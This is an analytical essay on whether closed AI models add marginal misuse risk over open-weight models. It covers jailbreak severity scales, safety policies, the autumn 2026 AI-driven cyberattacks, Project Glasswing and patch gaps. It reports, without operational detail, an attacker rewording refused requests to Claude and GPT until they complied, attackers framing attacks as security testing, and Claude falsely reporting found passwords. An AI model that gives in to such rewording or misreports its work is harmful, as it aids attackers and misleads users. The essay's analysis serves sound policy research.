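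If the bypass added almost nothing, blocking it prevented very little harm, while the shutdown had real downsides. Customers lost a tool they used for legitimate work, and European politicians renewed their calls for AI that a foreign government can't switch off. Running an open-weight model is one way to get that, so a shutdown meant to reduce misuse could push some customers towards models whose safeguards are easier to remove. There is no evidence yet of how many have switched for this reason. In Nolan's piece, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned of another risk, that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models.

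### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, to be drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard way to rate flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic published an early draft in July that covers only cyber jailbreaks.

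The draft has four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
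| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted tester knows it | Already public |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. Anthropic can raise the final level but not lower it.

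The baseline moves as other tools improve. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. A jailbroken model that does the same thing today scores zero, because an attacker could find the flaw with any scanner.

Based on Anthropic's test results, the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report would also score zero for capability gain. The jailbreak itself would be CJS-0 only if it couldn't unlock anything more dangerous. A universal jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's exploit-building in July would have scored high on the first two criteria.

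Adding the scores can give odd results when a jailbreak's gain is small but not zero. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 4. A well-known trick that works easily on many targets but adds little could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A broad technique that greatly helps experts, but takes skill to use and months to discover, could score 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. The first may well be more urgent if only trusted testers know the second. The second is much worse if a foreign intelligence service has spent those months finding it. Anthropic could use its discretion to raise the second technique's rating, but only if it knew who had the technique.

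Developers would also grade failures of their own products. A separate CNAS proposal, published on 26 June, would have CAISI and the National Security Agency handle jailbreak reports. The agencies would reproduce each attack and its variants and test them on models from across the industry. This would help with the main weakness in the evidence on Amazon's report, because government testers could check how much further the technique went.

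CNAS also has four criteria, three of which resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, distinguishes between jailbreaks that work for one answer, for a whole conversation, and for a long task that the model carries out by itself. This distinction is useful because closed models have kept more of their lead in long attacks than in building individual exploits, so a jailbreak that lasts through a long task is likely to add more.

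Anthropic and its partners don't appear to have published a finished scale, and no other developer seems to have adopted the draft. But Anthropic has used the draft's severity levels when reporting on Fable 5.1.

One part of the proposal did start quickly, a programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises it for letting researchers report without signing a confidentiality agreement, agree a publication date with Anthropic and warn other companies with the same weakness. But the programme doesn't pay researchers and covers only hacking, and most other developers don't accept jailbreak reports through their disclosure programmes. Biology, where closed models are more likely to be the binding case, has neither an equivalent programme nor a published severity scale.

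### How safety policies compare a model with its rivals

Developers also use marginal risk to decide which safeguards a new model needs. A rival's release can then change a company's obligations even if its own model hasn't changed.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, adding a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system with poor protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

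OpenAI's other main policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, works differently for biology. A model reaches the second of the framework's three tiers of biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a model can't drop out of the tier just because rivals have released equally helpful ones.

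The same document is OpenAI's public summary of how it complies with the safety part of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model without further protections if the total risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level. Even with a fixed baseline, OpenAI still has to judge what level is acceptable.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 and has kept it in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In earlier versions, Anthropic promised, with exceptions, to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the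 pace.

For chemical and biological weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve its existing protections regardless of what its rivals do. But it may also justify going ahead with a model partly on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks. If it does so while judging the industry-wide risk to be high, its public risk reports must explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
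- how much the comparison influenced the decision
- what benefits come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the safety officer. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to what rivals' models already make possible.

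The policy also includes a fixed baseline. Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons applies to models that can replace scarce human experts, and a footnote defines that scarcity relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

### When every release excuses the next

The obvious objection to these comparisons is that each release makes the next one look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe from misuse starts at 1%, and each new model adds 0.1 percentage points, which every developer considers too little to matter. After 30 releases, the chance is 4%. A developer that compared its model only with the previous one would never have seen a reason to stop. Compared with the tools that existed before the first release, the thirtieth model is part of a three-percentage-point increase.

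Marginal risk is more awkward to measure when two closed models are above T and easy to jailbreak, while open models are still below it. An attacker blocked from one closed model can use the other, so each company can correctly say that fixing only its own model would prevent nothing. Measured separately, each company's marginal risk is zero, even though together the two companies are responsible for all of the added harm.

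One answer is to exclude from the baseline any risk that someone can still fix. Anthropic comes close to this when it defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Published weights pose unavoidable risks because nobody can recall the copies. The risks from a rival's poorly protected service are avoidable, since the rival could add classifiers, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Counting those risks as unavoidable would let the company with the weakest protections set the standard for everyone else.

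That rule suits decisions about what safeguards a company should maintain. Someone deciding how urgently to respond to a newly discovered jailbreak should count everything an attacker can use today, including rival companies' badly protected models. Those models reduce what the jailbreak adds, at least until their developers fix them.

Another reply is that total risk doesn't have to rise with every release. Models also help defenders, and defences can improve between releases, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include a step on how easily defenders could adapt. But they acknowledge that their framework isn't a complete guide to releasing models. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits or make companies coordinate, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

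In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI worry that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They still think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it won't follow in practice. This is a good defence of admitting that competition affects safety decisions, but a weaker defence of the decisions themselves, since a company can be completely open about each small increase in risk and still contribute to a large one.

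The best protection against that is to report both comparisons. A moving baseline shows how much harm a particular safeguard or jailbreak fix can prevent now, while a fixed one, such as the tools of 2021 or 2023, shows how much more dangerous AI has become since then. When the first number is small and the second is large, tightening one company's safeguards won't help much, which leaves industry-wide rules or better defences.

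Anthropic has also promised that if it is clearly the first to build a model that can automate AI research, it won't rely on its rivals' behaviour and will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise doesn't cover a model that is first to reach a dangerous level only in biology or hacking, and it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. METR has counted twelve developers with published safety policies, so one company's restraint is of limited use if the others can still cite one another's behaviour to justify their own.

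## Which models attackers use, and what happened as open models caught up

Most of the evidence on closed and open models comes from tests, which can be checked against real attacks. If closed models are the binding case for some kind of harm, attackers who want to cause that harm should try to use them, and the harm should become more common once an open model is good enough. Autumn 2026 was the first good chance to look for this pattern in hacking, because Z.ai had just released an open model that could build exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview.

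### Recorded misuse of closed models

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a few decisions in each operation. The hackers got into a small number of the targets. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and over the next ten days banned the accounts and warned the victims and the authorities. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, which slowed the hackers down.

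Other reports from that year describe more familiar crimes. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. OpenAI reported in October that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, and that attackers were using its models to speed up old methods rather than to gain new abilities. Google reported in November that Russian military hackers had used malware against Ukraine that sent prompts to a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. The hackers reached the model through a hosting service instead of running it themselves.

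Anthropic stopped the espionage campaign fairly quickly, but AI companies don't always notice misuse. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a man who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. The case became known because someone gave a copy of his files to the research group OALABS. He was not very skilled, and he even edited his own résumé on the hacked computer from which he launched his attacks. He gave the models vague instructions and left them to work out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and got what he wanted.

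His files show only the warnings he received, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have noticed more than he knew. But the safeguards on both models didn't keep this level of ability from an unskilled attacker. Both models came out before Anthropic began blocking most hacking requests, as it does on Fable 5.

According to Uren, by June 2026 the same man could have done as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own hardware. If Uren is right, closed models were the binding case for this kind of hacking for about half a year at most, and they were badly protected during that time.

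### Why the record leans towards closed models

Most of these cases became public because a company examined its own traffic, which no company can do when someone runs an open-weight model privately. This could make the public record very misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 attackers use closed models and 60 run open models privately. Closed developers catch half of the attackers using their models, and investigators identify the model in one in 20 of the private cases. The record would contain 20 cases with closed models and 3 with open ones. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that 87% of attackers used closed models, when the actual share was 40%.

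The record also over-represents companies that look for misuse and publish what they find. A closed developer that never looks for misuse will have none to report, so the absence of reported incidents isn't evidence that attackers avoid its model.

Hackers showed signs of interest in open models well before the autumn. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release. A ransomware analyst said that criminals who had been buying stolen access to AI services, or chatbots built for crime, could now make their own versions. But Baker said that many of the AI-made exploits and malware in circulation weren't very good, and that few criminals yet had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

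*Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, reports that researchers found Chinese hackers had more than doubled their volume of attacks with DeepSeek's help. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it deserves little weight on its own. It also mentions Claude Code and ChatGPT, which suggests that attackers used whatever was convenient.

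### The release of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it withheld the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, Z.ai tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release.

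Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had already used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped American frontier models from helping.

The delay resembled Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders, but was much shorter. Since users can undo any extra refusal training, the main benefit was probably the partners' two-week head start.

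Little seemed to change at first after Z.ai published the weights. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Two months later, on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to the spread of hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A hacking framework is software that lets a language model carry out an intrusion step by step with little human help. The NCSC didn't estimate how many attackers used open models and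 how many bought resold access.

The framework that worried officials most was ARTEX, a free tool that its Chinese developer said he had intended for authorised security testing. It has no model of its own, so users connect it to a model of their choice, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version are still available. According to an FBI alert from November, reproduced in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and more than 1,600 of its control panels were visible on the internet.

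On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI-driven attacks in general. It said that campaigns since at least October had targeted governments, police and other critical sectors around the world. The FBI named neither the culprits nor the agencies they had attacked, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

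Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Attacks may have risen less than this, because a single attack on a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

It is easy to attribute all of this to open models, but the evidence differs a great deal from one event to the next.

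| Event | Reported role of AI | What is known about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions | Attackers used ARTEX | The FBI names no model |
| Attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise | Chinese state-backed hackers used ARTEX, according to Microsoft | The FBI names no model |
| Attack on the European Commission, detected on 22 October | Attackers used a public AI tool, reportedly ARTEX | The Commission didn't identify even the tool |
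| Rise in reported breaches in Japan | AI probably played a part in many of them | No general finding |
| Two critical flaws in PHP, fixed on 21 October | Researchers found them during AI-assisted audits | OpenAI and Google models |
| Technology outages in November | Officials blamed technical faults for most of them | No link to an attacker's model |

The PHP flaws caused great alarm because an estimated 70% of websites use the language and news of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. Organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites. Security researchers had found the flaws with models from OpenAI and Google, and reported them so that PHP's maintainers could fix them. By 26 October, attackers had exploited the flaws on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no one had reported mass exploitation. The episode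 shows how dangerous AI-assisted bug-finding could be if attackers used it, but it isn't evidence of harm from open models.

The attack on the European Commission was more damaging. It reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Investigators found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand.

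### What open models contributed

The best evidence about which models attackers use comes from their own servers. The FBI says that analysis of ARTEX installations controlled by attackers found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash models far ahead of the rest. A closed developer's ban figures can't provide this kind of evidence.

The sample includes only ARTEX users, who may favour Chinese models because the tool comes from China. Analysts are also more likely to find the servers of careless attackers, so the sample may overrepresent them.

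The finding also does not show that the attackers needed open weights. The FBI thinks they chose DeepSeek Flash because it was capable and cheap, and showed no noticeable safeguards when they presented their work as security testing. A cheap closed model with equally weak safeguards would have appealed to them just as much. If the attackers used DeepSeek's own paid service, the company could have detected and banned them. Open weights matter most when an attacker would otherwise lose access, and it is unclear how often that has happened.

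Attackers also used closed models. Amazon found that some groups used ARTEX to steal the keys to companies' AI accounts (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The groups then used those accounts to run the models that searched for more keys, so the victims paid for the operation.

GLM-5.3 explains surprisingly little of the rise. Its weights came out shortly before the rise began, but ARTEX had appeared only weeks earlier, so the timing fits both equally well. In August, before the weights were public, researchers found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

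The attacks give a better reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 was the main cause. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and gave examples such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. GLM-5.3 stood out from earlier open models because it was much better at building exploits for software flaws, but an attacker who finds a working key doesn't need an exploit.

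These attacks required a level of ability (T) well below that of Mythos Preview, and cheap open models had already reached it. The change in the autumn seems to have come from a convenient framework that let many more people use that ability. Stronger safeguards on Fable 5 or GPT-6 could have prevented few of these attacks.

This conclusion applies only to attacks that defenders can see. AI-driven attacks are currently easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that this may change if new frameworks are designed for stealth. A skilled group that had used GLM-5.3 to find an unknown flaw would have good reason to exploit the flaw sparingly, so three months is too short to rule out that this has happened. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reported "explosive growth" in successful attacks during November, though McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, which sells protection against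 such attacks.

### Lambert's and Uren's arguments

Before the worst of the autumn attacks, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected that a release would have caused more security incidents, but as "an acceleration" of existing harm rather than a step change. His evidence was GLM-5.3, a model of about the same ability whose weights had been public for over a month without much visible effect. In his view, the prediction that such a model would cripple critical systems was turning out to be wrong.

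A run of critical flaws and reported attacks followed, including the PHP flaws, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software, and he conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting disaster.

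He thought the situation could easily go from technology companies having to work much harder to public infrastructure failing, though so far the chaos had affected only those running large digital products. He also stressed that an exploit is only one part of an attack. He gave the example of the Firefox exploit that researchers built using GLM-5.3, which could steal files from a user's computer, but only if an attacker first got the user to visit a malicious website.

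Lambert's distinction between an acceleration and a step change has held up fairly well. The NCSC also describes attacks that are faster, cheaper and more persistent but rely on familiar weaknesses, and says good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it has seen.

However, the release of GLM-5.3 is poor evidence about the event he imagined. If Mythos had been released with open weights in April, attackers could have used it on software that no one had yet repaired with the help of such a model. GLM-5.3's weights came out more than four months later, after Project Glasswing and a summer of record patching. The mild aftermath could mean that this level of ability was never very dangerous, or that the delay had removed much of the danger.

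A large enough acceleration can also act like a step change. Suppose a response team can investigate 20 break-ins a month and normally faces 15. If break-ins quadruple to 60, the team leaves 40 a month uninvestigated, and the attackers in those cases can stay longer and do more damage. Lambert cites a report that cyber responders were already under strain in October, which he took as a sign that the system was working. It could equally have meant that the system was near its limit.

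In June, Tom Uren argued that open models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot, because trying to keep dangerous models from attackers was "an unwinnable battle". He thought governments should put less effort into requiring strong safeguards or banning exports of frontier models, and more into improving the security of their own and companies' systems.

At the time, Uren wrote that attackers couldn't simply ask an open model to run a fully automated campaign, and that these models mainly helped experts. Less than five months later, the FBI warned that ARTEX let people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once. For routine hacking, events have moved towards his position faster than he expected.

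His conclusion goes too far for the most difficult attacks. He wanted governments to prepare for everyone having a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. That may happen, but GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits and needs far more computing power than most people have at home. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wants to move beyond a focus on denying attackers access to frontier models. He expects attackers to fine-tune open models to find unknown flaws and to run long fraud schemes with little supervision. Using them to find unknown flaws would be much more serious than most of what the NCSC has seen so far.

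The case that the worst abilities are still confined to closed models rests mainly on tests, and the most recent result supports it. On 1 December the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the exercise had no planted flaw. This makes it more realistic than AISI's 32-step network, where the designers built in a path to the end. The two models are probably closed, since the most capable models in AISI's cyber tests have been closed since 2023.

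These positions conflict less than they appear to. Open models are already good enough to attack badly defended organisations, and most of the attacks investigators saw in the autumn were of this kind. Closed models are probably still better at long attacks on well-defended targets, and no public evidence yet shows that criminals can carry those out with AI. The autumn attacks did real damage, but the confirmed cases mostly involved stolen data and disrupted office systems, which fall short of severe misuse. We can't tell from them what will happen when an open model can reliably attack a power grid.

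### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, published the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. It asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each test was a single question, with no jailbreak or second try. About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would provide.

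This figure mostly describes open models, because 23 of the 27 models had open weights. Whether a model was open or closed didn't reliably predict how often it complied. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The important difference is that users can remove an open model's safety training. The benchmark included two open models modified this way, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

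Nine models gave accurate, usable answers to at least one request about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Since only four closed models took part, at least five of the nine were open-weight. The published summary doesn't separate explosives from the other categories, so this result doesn't show that open models give dangerous help in biology. But it suggests that closed models are not the binding case for some conventional attacks.

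Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths and involved at least 11 AI tools. The figures don't show that AI made the attacks possible or deadlier, and many of the attackers might have managed without it.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats?*, doubt that it will. They argue that many of the predicted threats are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. An open-weight model without safeguards could fit that description quite well. If they are right about terrorists' preferences, a typical attacker will use whichever adequate model is easiest to get, and safeguards on the best closed models will matter mainly for the rare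 group that wants to cause mass casualties and has the skill to try.

No one can yet check these expectations against a major attack. In October, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one. They made nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. Publishing predictions in advance is useful because, after an attack, people on every side will be tempted to treat it as proof of what they already believed.

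To use such an attack to compare closed and open models, investigators would need to identify the model the attacker used and, if it was a jailbroken closed model, test whether the best open model at the time could have given the same help.

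## What the delay is worth to defenders

Safeguards on closed models only delay misuse. The delay prevents harm to the extent that defences improve before an unprotected model becomes equally capable.

Suppose defenders need D months to protect themselves against a new ability, and an unprotected model reaches it L months after the first closed one. If defenders start work as soon as the closed model appears, they are exposed for D − L months, or not at all if L is at least D. With a five-month lag, defences that take three months are ready in time, while defences that take three years leave 31 months of exposure instead of 36. If defenders wait until attacks begin, they are exposed for all D months whatever the lag, so the delay only postpones the harm.

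### The adaptation buffer

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. She is responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but thinks trying to block access indefinitely would fail because any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach.

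She compares this with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch the large stocks at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent restrictions on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time. A year earlier, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, urging governments and companies to reduce the harm an AI ability does once it has spread.

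Toner still thinks keeping new models closed for a while is valuable, so her essay is not an argument against safeguards. She wants defenders to use the time for large, urgent projects, many of which don't involve AI. She also admits that the delay may be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly makes already downloaded models far better at hacking, much as Z.ai's post-training did for GLM-5.2.

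### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Hacking is the best test of the idea because the buffer for building sophisticated exploits ended in August 2026, about four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. During that time, defenders had Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) launched on 7 April with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

In the first weeks, about 50 of the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July.

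Anthropic also used its models to scan for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. The company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) tracks these flaws from discovery to repair.

| Stage | Partners' own software, April–July | Open-source projects, to 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Found | At least 129,000 verified | 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 |
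| Reported to maintainers | Mostly unnecessary, since partners were checking their own code | 5,087 |
| Fixed | No public total | 629 |
| Installed by users | No public figure | No public figure |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the open-source flaws reported to them. The security company VulnCheck gives an even lower number, 217, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The numbers differ mostly because they define a fixed flaw differently. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), VulnCheck counts only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report.

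By VulnCheck's narrower count, maintainers had fixed 202 flaws by 8 September, shortly after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The full number by then was probably between 202 and 629. Given how many flaws Anthropic had found, defenders of open-source software gained little from the delay.

Maintainers have fixed about 90 of these flaws a month since April, and at that rate clearing the other 4,458 would take about four years. That estimate is pessimistic because many of the reports are recent and some describe flaws that aren't real. But even at four times that rate, clearing the backlog would take about a year, well beyond the cyber lag of four to seven months that AISI measured.

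The main obstacle is the shortage of people to check and fix the flaws that the models find. Anthropic's outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had been sent to maintainers after this check. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down to give them more time to write fixes. Maintainers also spend time on reports they end up rejecting. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, according to VulnCheck, and had yet to assess nine others.

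Companies with paid staff seem to have done much better. Business customers used a Claude-based tool to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code rather than reporting flaws to volunteers. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Organisations often publish a flaw along with its fix, so the increase suggests a lot of repair work, though not all of it came from Glasswing.

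In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The dashboard now addresses part of this complaint, but outsiders still have to trust what the companies say about the partners' software, where most of the flaws were.

It is also hard to tell how much harm the fixes prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or the fixes may have arrived first. Between September and November, the number of entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws. Some of those people could be attackers. VulnCheck sells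 vulnerability data, so it has some interest in making Anthropic's results look bad, but it took most of its numbers from Anthropic's ledger.

### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a developer publishing a fix and users installing it. It is dangerous because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, then attack users who haven't updated.

Turning a published fix into a working attack used to take scarce experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws exploited after a fix was published took a month or more to exploit. Most organisations schedule their updates on the assumption that they have about that long.

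To measure how much of this time AI has removed, Anthropic researchers gave several Claude models 18 published fixes for Firefox (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). An N-day is a publicly known flaw that many devices still have. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. The fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before the Firefox release that contained them. The tests used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, so attacking the whole browser would have taken more work.

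The researchers then tested exploit-building from 21 Windows fixes, a harder task because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview again built eight working exploits, at about $2,000 each. Even a fairly fast system for managing Windows updates takes about a week to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices, and doesn't force them to restart until day 11. The best model on general sale at the time, Opus 4.8, built two of the Firefox exploits and none for Windows, even with its safeguards off.

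When Anthropic published these results in June, only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. By October an open model could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. The model used only information that was public when each version came out, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

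The result is less alarming in some respects than it sounds. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation that an attacker would have to repeat or copy. Every attack on the most recent versions also depended on a second flaw, which Mozilla fixed in the next release after Epoch AI reported it. The fix should make such attacks harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after Epoch AI spent about $100,000, though a stronger open model might succeed.

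The patch gap makes the timing of a repair more important. If maintainers fixed a flaw in May and users had installed the fix by August, GLM-5.3 came too late for attackers to use it against them. If maintainers publish the fix in December, anyone with GLM-5.3 and about $1,000 may be able to attack users who are slow to update. Most of the thousands of open-source flaws still unfixed when the buffer ended will have to be repaired under this greater risk.

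Software makers are responding with faster updates, and Firefox and Chrome now ship them every week. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, users who wait a week for the update are exposed for five days, while users who wait 19 days are exposed for 17. An exploit that takes a month to build would be too late in either case. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Keeping reports private helps less when a model can work out the flaw from the fix alone.

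Some devices can't keep up with any such schedule. Factory control systems and medical equipment often have fixed maintenance periods, and some depend on a single supplier for updates. Their owners need protection that doesn't depend on a particular fix, such as secure default settings, logins that require more than a password, and good records of network activity. Basic measures like these would also have stopped many of the attacks of autumn 2026, and defenders could have taken them without Mythos Preview.

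### Biological defences

Biological defences take longer to build, and nobody can deploy them to a whole population overnight. Toner's list includes screening synthetic DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks, developing vaccines and treatments, and stockpiling protective equipment. She calls it a sketch by a non-expert and gives no timetables, but recent history gives some idea of how long these measures take.

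| Defence | Past experience | What a few months could add |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | President Biden's AI order called for it in October 2023, and an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later | Suppliers could start or tighten their own checks |
| Disease surveillance | The US network for testing wastewater took about two years to reach 1,000 sites | More kinds of test at existing sites |
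| Vaccines | The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, after years of earlier research | Contracts and spare factory capacity |
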